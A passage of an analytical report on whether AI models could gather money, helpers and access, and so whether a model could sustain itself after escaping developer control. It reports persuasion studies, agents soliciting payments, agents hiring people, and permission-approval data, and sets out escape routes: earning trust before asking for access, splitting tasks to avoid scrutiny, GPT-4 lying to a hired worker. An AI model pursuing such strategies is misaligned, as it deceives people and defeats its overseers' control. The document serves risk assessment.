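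Information seems to explain much of why the other factors differed in their effects. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate only 62% of the time when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped.

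Models can also produce information much faster than people. In the comparison with experts, they wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made an average of 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. An exchange of short messages between a model and a busy employee might be closer to these conditions than to those in which models won easily.

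Personal tailoring added surprisingly little persuasive effect, but the models had only basic facts about each participant and a short explanation of their views. An assistant that has handled someone's email for a year has far more information about them, and the experiment does not show how much more persuasive that would make it.

These gains may not carry over to actions. In the petition experiment, all eight strategies raised signing, by 16 to 24 percentage points. The most effective one let the model mix techniques freely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people into a conversation, rather than choosing the right technique.

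### What the experiments leave out

The researchers paid people to talk to the models, but outside an experiment most people could ignore the message. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion in the real world, even though any political campaign could use it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that models probably don't yet beat professionals outside the laboratory, but adds that persuasion is much harder to measure than ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

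These are good reasons to doubt that models are about to swing elections, but weaker reasons to think that a model could not find one person to pay a bill. A campaign has to persuade many thousands of voters who are also hearing from the other side, whereas the model in the example needs only one donor and can ignore everyone who doesn't reply.

The experiments also involved strangers who talked for a few minutes. Over months, a model could build trust by being useful, or people could learn not to believe it. The quiz results give some support to the idea that people would learn not to believe it. At the start, people chose the answer Claude argued for about 13 percentage points more often than they did with human persuaders. Claude's rate then fell by about a point with each question, mainly when it was arguing for the wrong answer.

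But Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people plenty of chances to catch it. A model that was honest for months before asking for one improper favor would give them far fewer. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes a model used for safety research that takes this approach, earning credibility by helping and then asking for wider access so that it can help more. The experiments above do not test this approach, although *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that AISI has also run longer studies of people's attachment to models.

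It is also unclear how well warnings and training work. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and Claude still misled many of them. Catching the model in a deception had more effect. Quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. There was no similar drop with human persuaders. In the conspiracy experiment, a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments.

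We can't infer much from this about a bank clerk who has had fraud training and has to follow a fixed procedure. The clerk may be much harder to persuade than someone taking an online survey, and a required second signature could stop the model even if the clerk believed everything it said.

### How a few people can be enough

The same average effect can come from very different reactions. If models move opinions by 14 points on average, that could mean everyone moved 14 points, or that one person in seven moved 98 points and the rest didn't move. The two cases might matter about equally in an election, but the second would be much more useful to a model trying to recruit a helper.

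The experiments suggest that persuasion affects people unevenly. Quiz takers followed Claude anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. Much of this variation was luck, since each person answered only ten questions. If everyone had been equally easy to persuade, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual figure was 20, so some people really were more compliant than others. Costello and colleagues found that arguing against conspiracy theories produced more large changes in belief than arguing for them, although models could shift the average substantially in both directions.

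A small average effect can also greatly increase the number of people willing to do something extreme. Suppose willingness to help a model follows a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations above the average, about 32 in a million, would pay its bills. Then a conversation raises everyone's willingness by a fifth of a standard deviation, about as much as one set of instructions raised support for the petitions. Most people would behave as before, but the number willing to pay would more than double, to 72 in a million. Real willingness may not follow a bell curve, so the exact figures are only illustrative, but small shifts often have large effects at the extremes.

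The number of people a model would have to ask depends on the probability *p* that each one agrees to help. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, a model that talks to 10,000 people has a 63% chance of finding a helper, and one that talks to 30,000 has a 95% chance.

Ordinary experiments are too small to detect such low rates. A test with 1,000 participants would miss a one-in-10,000 response about 90% of the time. Even if all 1,000 refused, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about three in 1,000. If the rate were three in 1,000, a model that asked 1,500 people would have about a 99% chance of persuading at least one. To support an inability claim, the developer would need a much larger test, or a good reason to think the model could not reach many people.

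Sometimes a model can't approach enough people to make finding a helper likely. If one person in 10,000 would help, a model that can approach only a company's 500 employees has about a 5% chance of finding one. Employees can also report the request. Suppose one in 1,000 would help, one in 100 would report the model, and a single report ends the attempt. The model's chance of finding a helper before someone reports it is then at most one in 11, however large the company is.

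These calculations assume that the model picks people at random, which it has no reason to do. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a small fraction of ambitious employees at an AI company might weaken security in return for enormous personal gain, and a model that worked with them every day might be able to identify them. To estimate *p* properly, a developer would have to let the model choose whom to approach, because a random sample would consist mostly of people it would not approach.

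## Money: donations, payments and investment

The model in the invented example needs $4,000 every month. Such a model could persuade hundreds of people to pay and still run out of money, because most people who give money to a stranger give only a little, and running all day is a continuous expense.

### The break-even condition

An agent's income depends on how many people it reaches, what share of them pay, and how much each payer gives. It also needs an account that can receive the money and pay its bills. If it has one, it can keep itself running as long as

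*n* × *p* × *g* ÷ *c* ≥ 1

where *n* is the number of messages it sends each day, *p* is the share of messages that bring a payment, *g* is the average payment after fees, and *c* is the daily running cost. Below 1, the agent uses up whatever money it started with. Above 1, it can save the difference or pay for a second copy of itself.

In another invented case, an agent costs $10 a day to run, sends 200 messages a day and gets $20 from each person who pays. It breaks even if one message in 400 brings a payment. At one in 1,000, it earns an average of $4 a day, so it loses $6 a day and eventually stops. At one in 250, it earns an average of $16 a day and can grow.

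An agent with little saved can also run out of money through bad luck. Even if one person pays per 250 messages on average, an agent that starts with $30 has about a 9% chance of running out before anyone pays.

Sending more messages can make up for a low success rate, but only if messages are cheap. At one payer per 1,000, each message earns two cents on average. The agent could break even by sending 500 a day if the extra 300 cost almost nothing and reach people as generous as the first 200. If each extra message costs more than two cents, sending more increases the loss.

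Repeat payments help more. Suppose the agent still persuades only one person in 1,000, but each supporter pays $20 every month and nobody cancels. After three months it has 18 supporters, who together pay $360 a month, against monthly costs of $300. It needs about $240 to cover the shortfall in the first two months. Assuming that nobody cancels is generous, since the effects of persuasion on opinions mostly fade, but an agent that stays in touch with its supporters might keep many of them.

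The average payment per message can also depend heavily on a few very large gifts. If one person in a million would give $50,000, that adds five cents to the average, more than the two cents from the $20 payers in the one-in-1,000 case. The agent would usually miss this donor, because at 200 messages a day it would take almost 14 years to reach a million people. To have a good chance of finding the donor sooner, it would have to reach many people at once or know whom to ask.

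### Experiments with donations

Researchers have measured how well models ask for money, though only with very small sums. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, without knowing who had written which. Participants then divided a $0.10 bonus between themselves and the charities.

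GPT-4.5's posts did slightly better than the human posts. In the first experiment, where students and postgraduates with training in behavioral science wrote the human posts, the average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, where ordinary Americans wrote the human posts and competed for a $10 prize, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Tailoring the posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised donations in the second experiment but not in the first.

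Even the larger of the two differences, about 27%, would raise the invented agent's income only from $4 a day to about $5, which is still too little to support it. Because the posts competed for the same ten cents, the experiments show which posts attracted more of the money, not whether reading them made people more generous overall. On overall generosity, Caffier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave more after a personalized conversation with a chatbot than after one on an unrelated topic.

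In the first experiment, 90% of people gave something, and in the second, 77% did. In a similar experiment in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), which compared charity advertisements from different writing sources, participants gave the wildlife charity WWF an average of £0.72 out of £1.50. These rates are unsuitable for the break-even formula because the participants had just received the money, the researchers had put the decision in front of them, and the recipients were real charities. A stranger who receives an email from an agent has to notice it, trust it and pay with their own money.

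Two older tests measured more directly whether a model could get money out of someone. In Money Talks, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, a chatbot tried to talk people into giving a bonus payment to charity. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from a second model. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. AISI's RepliBench then tested some of the same abilities, also with simulated people. Simulated targets are cheap and safe to test on, but unlike most real people, they read every message.

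### Agents that email strangers

In the late summer of 2026, AI agents began emailing journalists, lawyers and academics to ask for money. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the agents came from iLands, a company that lets people create agents and gives the agents tools to act on the internet by themselves. Most offered a service for a small fee, such as fact-checking an article for $20. Others asked for donations.

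The agents need money because iLands charges them to run, in an internal currency called tokens. In a post reproduced by Smith (2026), its founder, Kaixin Tang, said that a thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing, and that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average. An agent that reaches zero goes into a recoverable state called "Deep Rest".

The average agent costs 23 cents a day, and its starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. A single $20 payment would cover another 87 days. That is a small sum, but at least one agent failed to earn it. An agent called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child, told the magazine Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform, and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*).

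Yun's figures come from an email written to win sympathy, and agents that were doing well had less reason to write to journalists about their finances. Still, other agents gave similar accounts. One offered Koebler a news tip with the subject line "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

Tang reported that only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had reached a balance of zero. The rest were not necessarily supporting themselves, because iLands was paying much of the cost and many agents may still have been spending their starting balances.

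The agents probably hurt their chances by choosing poor targets. Futurism doesn't publish AI-written articles, and could have generated them for free if it did. The freelance writer behind Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) got more than a dozen offers in three days from agents trying to do the writer's own job, typically for around $25. Agents also chose the same target as one another. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research, so the agents were choosing whom to approach.

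When agents depend on small payments, each new agent that writes to the same people makes them less likely to answer the next one. These messages also lead to restrictions. Tang apologized to Sebo, added an unsubscribe option, and said that iLands was reviewing limits on how much its agents could send.

Kudzu, an agent that ran on a laptop outside iLands, did no better. Its owner had told it to earn money. According to Koebler's *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026), the owner spent $147.17 on computing and Kudzu earned nothing. Kudzu had mainly tried to sell its work rather than ask for gifts, so its failure is stronger evidence about the demand for what it offered than about its ability to persuade.

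### Fundraising in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer and web access, pursue a shared goal while people watch online. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. According to *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, a post promoting the campaign, the money came from 17 supporters of the first charity and 9 of the second. The average gift was therefore about $76.

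People had set up the computers, the chat room and the live stream. The agents chose the charity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet created the donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent a press release. Some other work was much less competent. Claude wrote donors a thank-you email but made up the address, and Reddit suspended another agent, o1, for being a bot.

In 2026 the organizers repeated the experiment with much more capable models, this time to benefit Doctors Without Borders. The agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised only $510 (Tekofsky 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*).

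Tekofsky mainly blames a loss of human interest. In 2025, viewers were the main source of donations and could talk to the agents in the chat. In 2026, only agents could use the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Another reason was that the organizers prohibited unsolicited outreach, a rule that one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), describes in *$320 Raised for MSF!*. The 2026 total therefore can't show how much the models could have raised if they had been free to contact anyone. But the comparison suggests that general ability is a poor guide to how much money a model can raise, since having an audience seems to have mattered more.

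Donors gave to well-known charities through ordinary fundraising websites, so the agents needed no account of their own to receive the money, and donors had to trust only the charity. A model raising money for its own running costs would have to persuade people that it was itself a good cause, or lie about where the money was going.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts jokes and strange philosophical remarks on X, is the oldest case and by far the most successful. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, made it by further training an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin.

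Andreessen had found the account and begun chatting with it. The Daily Dot reported that when he suggested a grant, the bot replied with a list of needs: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", according to IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding*, and asked where to send the money.

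In October, an anonymous developer inspired by the bot's posts created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which reached a total market value of $300 million, as Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) recount in *Truth Terminal*. The bot's share was worth more than $1 million, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. That figure is based on the market price, and selling all of the bot's coins at once would probably have brought in much less.

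It is hard to say how much of this the model did, because Ayrey chose among its possible outputs and filtered its posts. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that Ayrey admitted the system was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot or Ayrey controlled the wallet. Helm describes the gift as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. If so, Andreessen was supporting Ayrey's work as an artist as much as the chatbot.

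Truth Terminal shows that a model can attract a large gift without being very capable, though not that a model can raise $50,000 by itself. It ran on Llama 70B, which by today's standards is weak at almost everything, including the long, complicated tasks behind Anthropic's doubts about self-funding. One rich person still gave it money because they found it entertaining.

The model also had a partner, Ayrey, who posted for it, looked after it and could deal with the outside world. If a developer argues, reasonably, that an escaped model would have no such partner, then the inability claim depends on nobody volunteering to be one. Ayrey told CIP that the bot had persuaded him, its creator, to act on its behalf.

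### Holding money without a bank

A model that persuades someone to pay still needs somewhere to put the money. In RepliBench, no model could forge an ID good enough to pass a financial identity check, but several could send cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency avoids the check because anyone can create a wallet without a bank's approval. A wallet needs only a secret key and an address derived from it.

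Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain why cryptocurrency makes an agent's money hard to control. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a transfer, and governments can order it to do so. With a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, no single organization can normally do either. A bitcoin address also doesn't reveal whether its owner is a person or a program.

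Companies and governments have more control where cryptocurrency meets ordinary money. Exchanges, which convert it into dollars or pounds, often have to identify their customers. Issuers of stablecoins, digital coins meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can block addresses and freeze funds. Marino and Juels note that enforcement is uneven and people find ways around it.

In the main example, a wallet would let the model receive $4,000 in bitcoin, but its cloud provider requires a payment card and proof of identity. The model would have to find a provider that accepts cryptocurrency without checking who is paying, or a person willing to pay the bill in exchange for the coins. New payment systems such as x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents directly in stablecoins, may make this easier. Asking for cryptocurrency probably also reduces the number of payers, since many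 people don't own any.

Permanent transfers can hurt the agent as well as whoever is trying to stop it. Marino and Juels describe an agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent lost $100,000 when an attacker inserted a command into its instructions. An agent that works for months to raise money for its running costs could lose all of it in one mistake, and no bank could reverse the transfer.

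Marino and Juels argue that the mere ability to use cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability. This seems too broad, because an agent with an empty wallet can't buy anything. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email he received from an agent that had a wallet holding $4.75, a rented server and 24 hours to reach $10. According to the email, the agent was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity or get around identity checks. It already had a way to hold and spend money but lacked someone to send it the other $5.25.

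### What the money would buy

The cost of running an agent varies widely. An average iLands agent costs 23 cents a day, but it does very little. In AISI's December network test, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, or $260 a day. An agent running continuously at that rate and sending 200 messages a day would cover its cost if one message in 15 brought a $20 payment.

The table compares the amounts that the agents in these cases raised, or tried to raise, with the $4,000 monthly running cost assumed in the main example and with GPT-6.2 Astra's hourly running cost in AISI's test.

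| Sum | Time on the example model's hardware | Time running GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| $20, the first sale Yun was hoping for | Under 4 hours | Under 2 hours |
| $510, AI Village in 2026 | 4 days | 2 days |
| $1,984, AI Village in 2025 | 15 days | 8 days |
| $50,000, Truth Terminal's grant | A year | 6 months |
| $1 million, Truth Terminal's coins at their market price | 20 years | 10 years |

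These sums bear most directly on the claim that a model could not run itself outside its developer's control. In the example, the failure level for this claim, the amount of a resource at which it stops being true, is $4,000 a month. None of the agents asking for small payments came close, and the better of the two charity campaigns raised about half that amount. This supports the narrow claim that current models would struggle to cover their running costs with small payments from strangers. It gives much less support to the claim that a model could not find one wealthy backer, since $50,000 would pay for a year.

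A model in hiding would find it harder to attract such a backer. Truth Terminal and the AI Village both raised their money in public, with human help and no reason to keep quiet. An escaped model that advertised itself this way would alert its developer, who could ask the hosting company to shut it down. If it asked people privately instead, it would lose the large audience that seems to have brought in most of the money. Anthropic's argument that an escaped model would run out of funds is therefore stronger if the model also has to avoid attention, and a developer relying on that argument should say so.

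A few hundred dollars can matter in a cyberattack. The AI Village's $510 would pay for three runs like those in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's network. But most human attackers could get that much without a persuasive model, and money wouldn't remove the model's safeguards. The money matters more when a model acts alone and has to pay for its own attempts.

Claims about novel weapons and AI research depend much less on sums of this size. A donation would help someone make a novel weapon mainly if it were enough to hire a rare expert. Even Truth Terminal's $1 million would add little to the computers an AI company already has.

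## Employment: models that get hired and models that hire

A job would give the model in the invented example the monthly income it needs, along with a work account and colleagues who expect requests from a new hire. The model would have to pass the employer's checks to get the job. A model could instead hire someone who can do physical work, show an ID and sign a contract. It would need money and a worker who doesn't object to the task.

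### Getting hired

Companies already use models openly for a lot of work, but the models don't earn wages. The company pays the developer or whoever runs the agent, and either of them can switch the model off. To keep what it earned, a model acting alone would have to sell its work directly or take a job under a false identity.

Direct sales have gone badly so far, as Kudzu and the iLands agents showed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which examines what an agent would need to support itself, mentions one that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That is roughly $870 a month, about a fifth of what the example model needs. The paper also cites a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, though current models would probably do much better. Greater skill would not remove the other obstacle the paper describes,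 the lack of a legal identity.

The best evidence about false identities comes from schemes that people ran. Friden (2026), in *Thousands of North Korean IT workers are infiltrating corporate America*, reports that North Korean operatives have applied for remote jobs at American companies and that many were hired. They used stolen identities, had AI write their résumés and help with interview questions, and relied on laptop farms, where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that someone abroad can use them. These cases show that employers' checks can fail, but not that a model could get past them by itself.

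**Application.** Models can do this alone. They write good résumés, and sending a hundred applications costs them little more than sending one.

A model can probably get through a written or phone interview. An agent described below held phone interviews as the employer, which takes similar skills. Video interviews are harder, and in the North Korean schemes AI helped human applicants rather than replacing them. A model could also pay a person to do the interview. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports an online listing that offered $60 an hour for someone to pose as another person in job interviews and daily team meetings. A related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications.

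Passing the identity check still seems to require a person, since no model in RepliBench could forge a convincing ID. The North Koreans avoided this problem by using real people's details.

A remote employer often posts a laptop to the new hire's home, where somebody has to receive it, plug it in and leave it on. After that, a model could do the work over a remote connection, much as the North Korean workers did.

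The stand-in does only a small part of the job. Suppose the job pays $8,000 a month and the stand-in works 30 hours at $60 an hour, or $1,800. That leaves $6,200, well above the example model's failure level of $4,000. One successful application could therefore cover the model's bills, whereas small donations would have to come from hundreds of people. But the wages would go into the stand-in's bank account, and a model has no legal way to recover them if the stand-in keeps everything.

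### The GPT-4 test of 2023

The best-known case of a model hiring someone is ARC Evals' test of GPT-4, in which the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The researchers told GPT-4 to find a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. They supplied the account and operated the website for it. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

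GPT-4 wrote the messages, including the lie, and people provided almost everything else. The offer of payment was enough to start the conversation, and GPT-4 had to persuade the worker only when the worker wondered who was asking. Agents can now use websites without human help, but they still need an account and some money.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets software post jobs directly. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could therefore pay a worker without needing a bank account.

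The site has far more workers than jobs. According to its founder's profile at Y Combinator, which funds startups, it had 500,000 users after two weeks. On February 20, Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 public listings. Software had posted 99 of them, possibly under a person's direction. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median number of applications per listing was 29.

Few of these jobs seem to have led to finished, paid work. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no worker on record. The listings together offered 12,049 places, and workers had filled fewer than 3% of them. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task and sent proof, but never heard back or got paid. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

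By May 31 there were more listings but still little sign of a working market. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. Two rival sites were almost empty. After YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other posts that contained no task, 779 listings remained, of which 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot. This may be an undercount, because in February all 99 listings posted by software were labelled "human", so workers could not use the label to tell who was hiring them.

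Three-quarters of the agent-labeled tasks required physical action, compared with 45% of the human-labeled tasks. This is consistent with agents hiring people mainly for what software can't do, though the 72 tasks came from only 20 requester names, and 30 of the tasks were research fieldwork. The February listings also included physical errands, such as photographing a glacier for $10 and delivering an item to someone in Barcelona at an exact time.

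Some listings asked workers to open accounts. One offered $12 to $15 for each new Gmail and Google Voice account and drew 87 applications. Another offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform and drew 35. Nobody knows how many of those applicants would have opened an account, or whether a person or an agent made the offer. Still, $150 is a small part of the example model's monthly bill, and the 35 applications are a reason to doubt any claim that no one would open an account for a stranger.

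Marketplaces could block the crudest requests with simple rules. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven, such as flagging any mention of account creation, and caught 51 abusive listings with one false alarm. They acknowledge that a careful requester could evade the rules by rewording the task.

### Businesses run by agents

Agents have had more success hiring when a company backed them. Andon Labs, an AI research company in San Francisco, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop. Luna, which was built on Anthropic's Claude models, advertised on job sites and interviewed 20 candidates by phone. The founders told Good Morning America that they only watched, and that Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Moneywise reports that one hire, Felix Johnson, took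 the job even though he had been wary of AI recruitment scams.

Andon Labs gave a café in Stockholm to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona worked out that the café needed someone to make the coffee, posted jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, and held phone interviews, an Andon Labs employee told Euronews (2026). It rejected some candidates as underqualified for specialty coffee and hired two baristas, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also applied for permits and set up the electricity and internet, and the café later passed a labor inspection.

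Andon Labs provided what an escaped model would lack. It is the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Its founders had to sign the shop's lease, and its staff still approve significant purchases. Candidates could look up a real company before accepting, so their willingness to work for Luna is weak evidence of how they would respond to an anonymous agent. The experiments do show that current models can handle recruitment when an existing company backs them.

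Neither agent has shown that it can run a business well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona's café took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was setup costs, but some went on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Without a backer, Mona would soon have been unable to pay its baristas.

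Luna was a lax manager. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Another employee called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" in Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*. Poor supervision would be a serious problem for a harmful plan that needed a team of people for months, but much less of a problem if the model only needed somebody to open one account.

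### When money is enough

Money can replace trust when the task looks harmless. Someone who photographs a glacier for $10 doesn't need to know who wants the picture. Someone asked to open a bank account for a stranger will probably want to know why, and more money may not settle the question. A simple model of the worker's decision shows how the two differ. The worker accepts if

*w* ≥ *t* + *q* × *L*

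where *w* is the payment, *t* is what the worker's time is worth, *q* is the worker's own estimate of the chance that the task leads to trouble, and *L* is what that trouble would cost. Paying more raises *w*. Persuasion lowers *q*.

Suppose that opening a cloud account takes $20 worth of time and that trouble would cost the worker $5,000. A worker who puts the chance of trouble at 1% will do it for $70, while one who puts it at 20% will want $1,020. A convincing explanation that moves the second worker to the first worker's estimate saves the model $950. The model might instead offer the full $1,020, but such a large payment for a few minutes' work looks suspicious and could raise *q* further. The formula also leaves out conscience. Some people would refuse at any price to help with something they thought was wrong, so the model would have to change their view of the task's purpose.

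A model can sometimes avoid both problems by dividing the work. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a possible scheme in which one worker creates verified accounts, a second represents those accounts in professional settings, and neither knows about the other. Each sees a small, ordinary job, so has less reason to ask questions. This doesn't work for a lease, because one person has to take on the whole obligation, often for a year or more.

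The model has to trust the worker too. RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow until the worker finishes the task. This works well for a photograph, which the model can check. Escrow is less useful when the worker is providing an account, since the worker could hand over the password, collect the money and lock the model out the next day.

### What one willing person changes

The table shows what changes for a model with no money, accounts or helpers if one person opens bank and cloud accounts for it, or signs a lease. The entries are judgments based on the cases above.

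| Resource | Model alone | A person opens the accounts | A person signs a lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity for a bank or cloud provider | None | The provider accepts the person's | No change |
| $4,000 a month | Unlikely from small payments | No new money, but the model can receive wages and pay bills | Harder, because it also owes rent |
| Computers | None | It can rent them if it has the money | It has somewhere to put its own, if it can buy them and get someone to install them |
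| Physical work | Single tasks, if it can pay in cryptocurrency | It can also pay people who want ordinary money | Staff have a workplace and deliveries have an address |
| Password for a company's network | None | No change | No change |
| Expertise in developing novel weapons | Whatever the model has | No change | No change, though an expert would have somewhere to work |

The accounts matter much more than the lease for the claim that a model could not run itself independently, because they remove the identity check and leave money as the main obstacle. A lease matters more for plans that need equipment and staff in one place. Neither would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol take over AISI's test network, because it needed a login there.

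The person can also change their mind. If a helper has a 10% chance of closing the account in any month, the model has a 28% chance of still having the account after a year. If three helpers each hold an account and decide independently, the chance that at least one account survives the year is 63%, and a model that can recruit replacements would do better. An inability claim that depends on helpers losing interest therefore also depends on how quickly the model can find new ones.

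## Access: passwords, permissions and trusted relationships

The model in the invented example can take money from anyone, because one person's dollar is as good as another's, but usually only a few people can give it the password to a particular system. If a network has three administrators and each has a 2% chance of agreeing to a request, the model has about a 6% chance of getting in, however many other people it could persuade. Often it can't buy the password either, because an administrator who sells one risks losing their career or going to prison.

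In some ways, access is easier to get than money. Someone who shares a password still has it afterward, so sharing it may not seem like a loss, and many copies of a model can use the same password. The owner can withdraw access by changing the password or disconnecting an account, but only after noticing that something is wrong. Even then, the model can keep any files it has already copied.

People give agents a lot of access by using them, and give more when an agent asks for permission. A model might also get access by deceiving someone, or be given it as part of a job.

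### Accounts that users connect

Personal agents act for a user through the user's own accounts. OpenAI's agent, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI launched it in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened it to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half.

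If an inability claim assumes that a model has no email address or means of payment, a product like Dots makes that assumption false on the day it is released. The model doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the product is designed for users to connect their accounts. With millions of users, even unusual kinds of access become likely. If one user in 100,000 ran an important computer system and connected a work account to Dots, 10 million users would include 100 such people.

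These connections matter more for claims about what a model could do during ordinary use than for the claim that it could not run independently. A request sent from a colleague's real email address, for example, needs much less persuasion than one from a stranger. An escaped copy would probably lose these connections unless it also took the credentials, and users would notice strange purchases.

Programmers often give agents broad permissions too. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started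 with permission requests turned off.

### Permission requests

When Claude Code did ask for permission, users approved 97% of its requests. Most of these were probably for harmless, routine commands, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test is whether people refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The agent had not tried to persuade them, so the other 910 seem to have approved the request out of habit alone.

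Testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a harmful plan needed approval for five dangerous commands and each decision were independent, testers would approve all five 39% of the time at the early rate and 77% of the time at the later rate.

The testers were working in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to show that people review requests badly, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check called auto mode. And users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections may reflect design preferences rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans.

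Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If auto mode's mistakes had been unrelated to the testers', the testers should have caught about 16. A human approval added after the automated check might therefore catch even fewer dangerous commands than the 13.6% figure suggests, because people tend to miss the same commands that the check misses.

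In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. This helps when the check is wrongly blocking legitimate work, but it also means the user takes over just when the check has blocked the most actions. After repeated blocks, the user might be more alert, or might just want to get the work finished.

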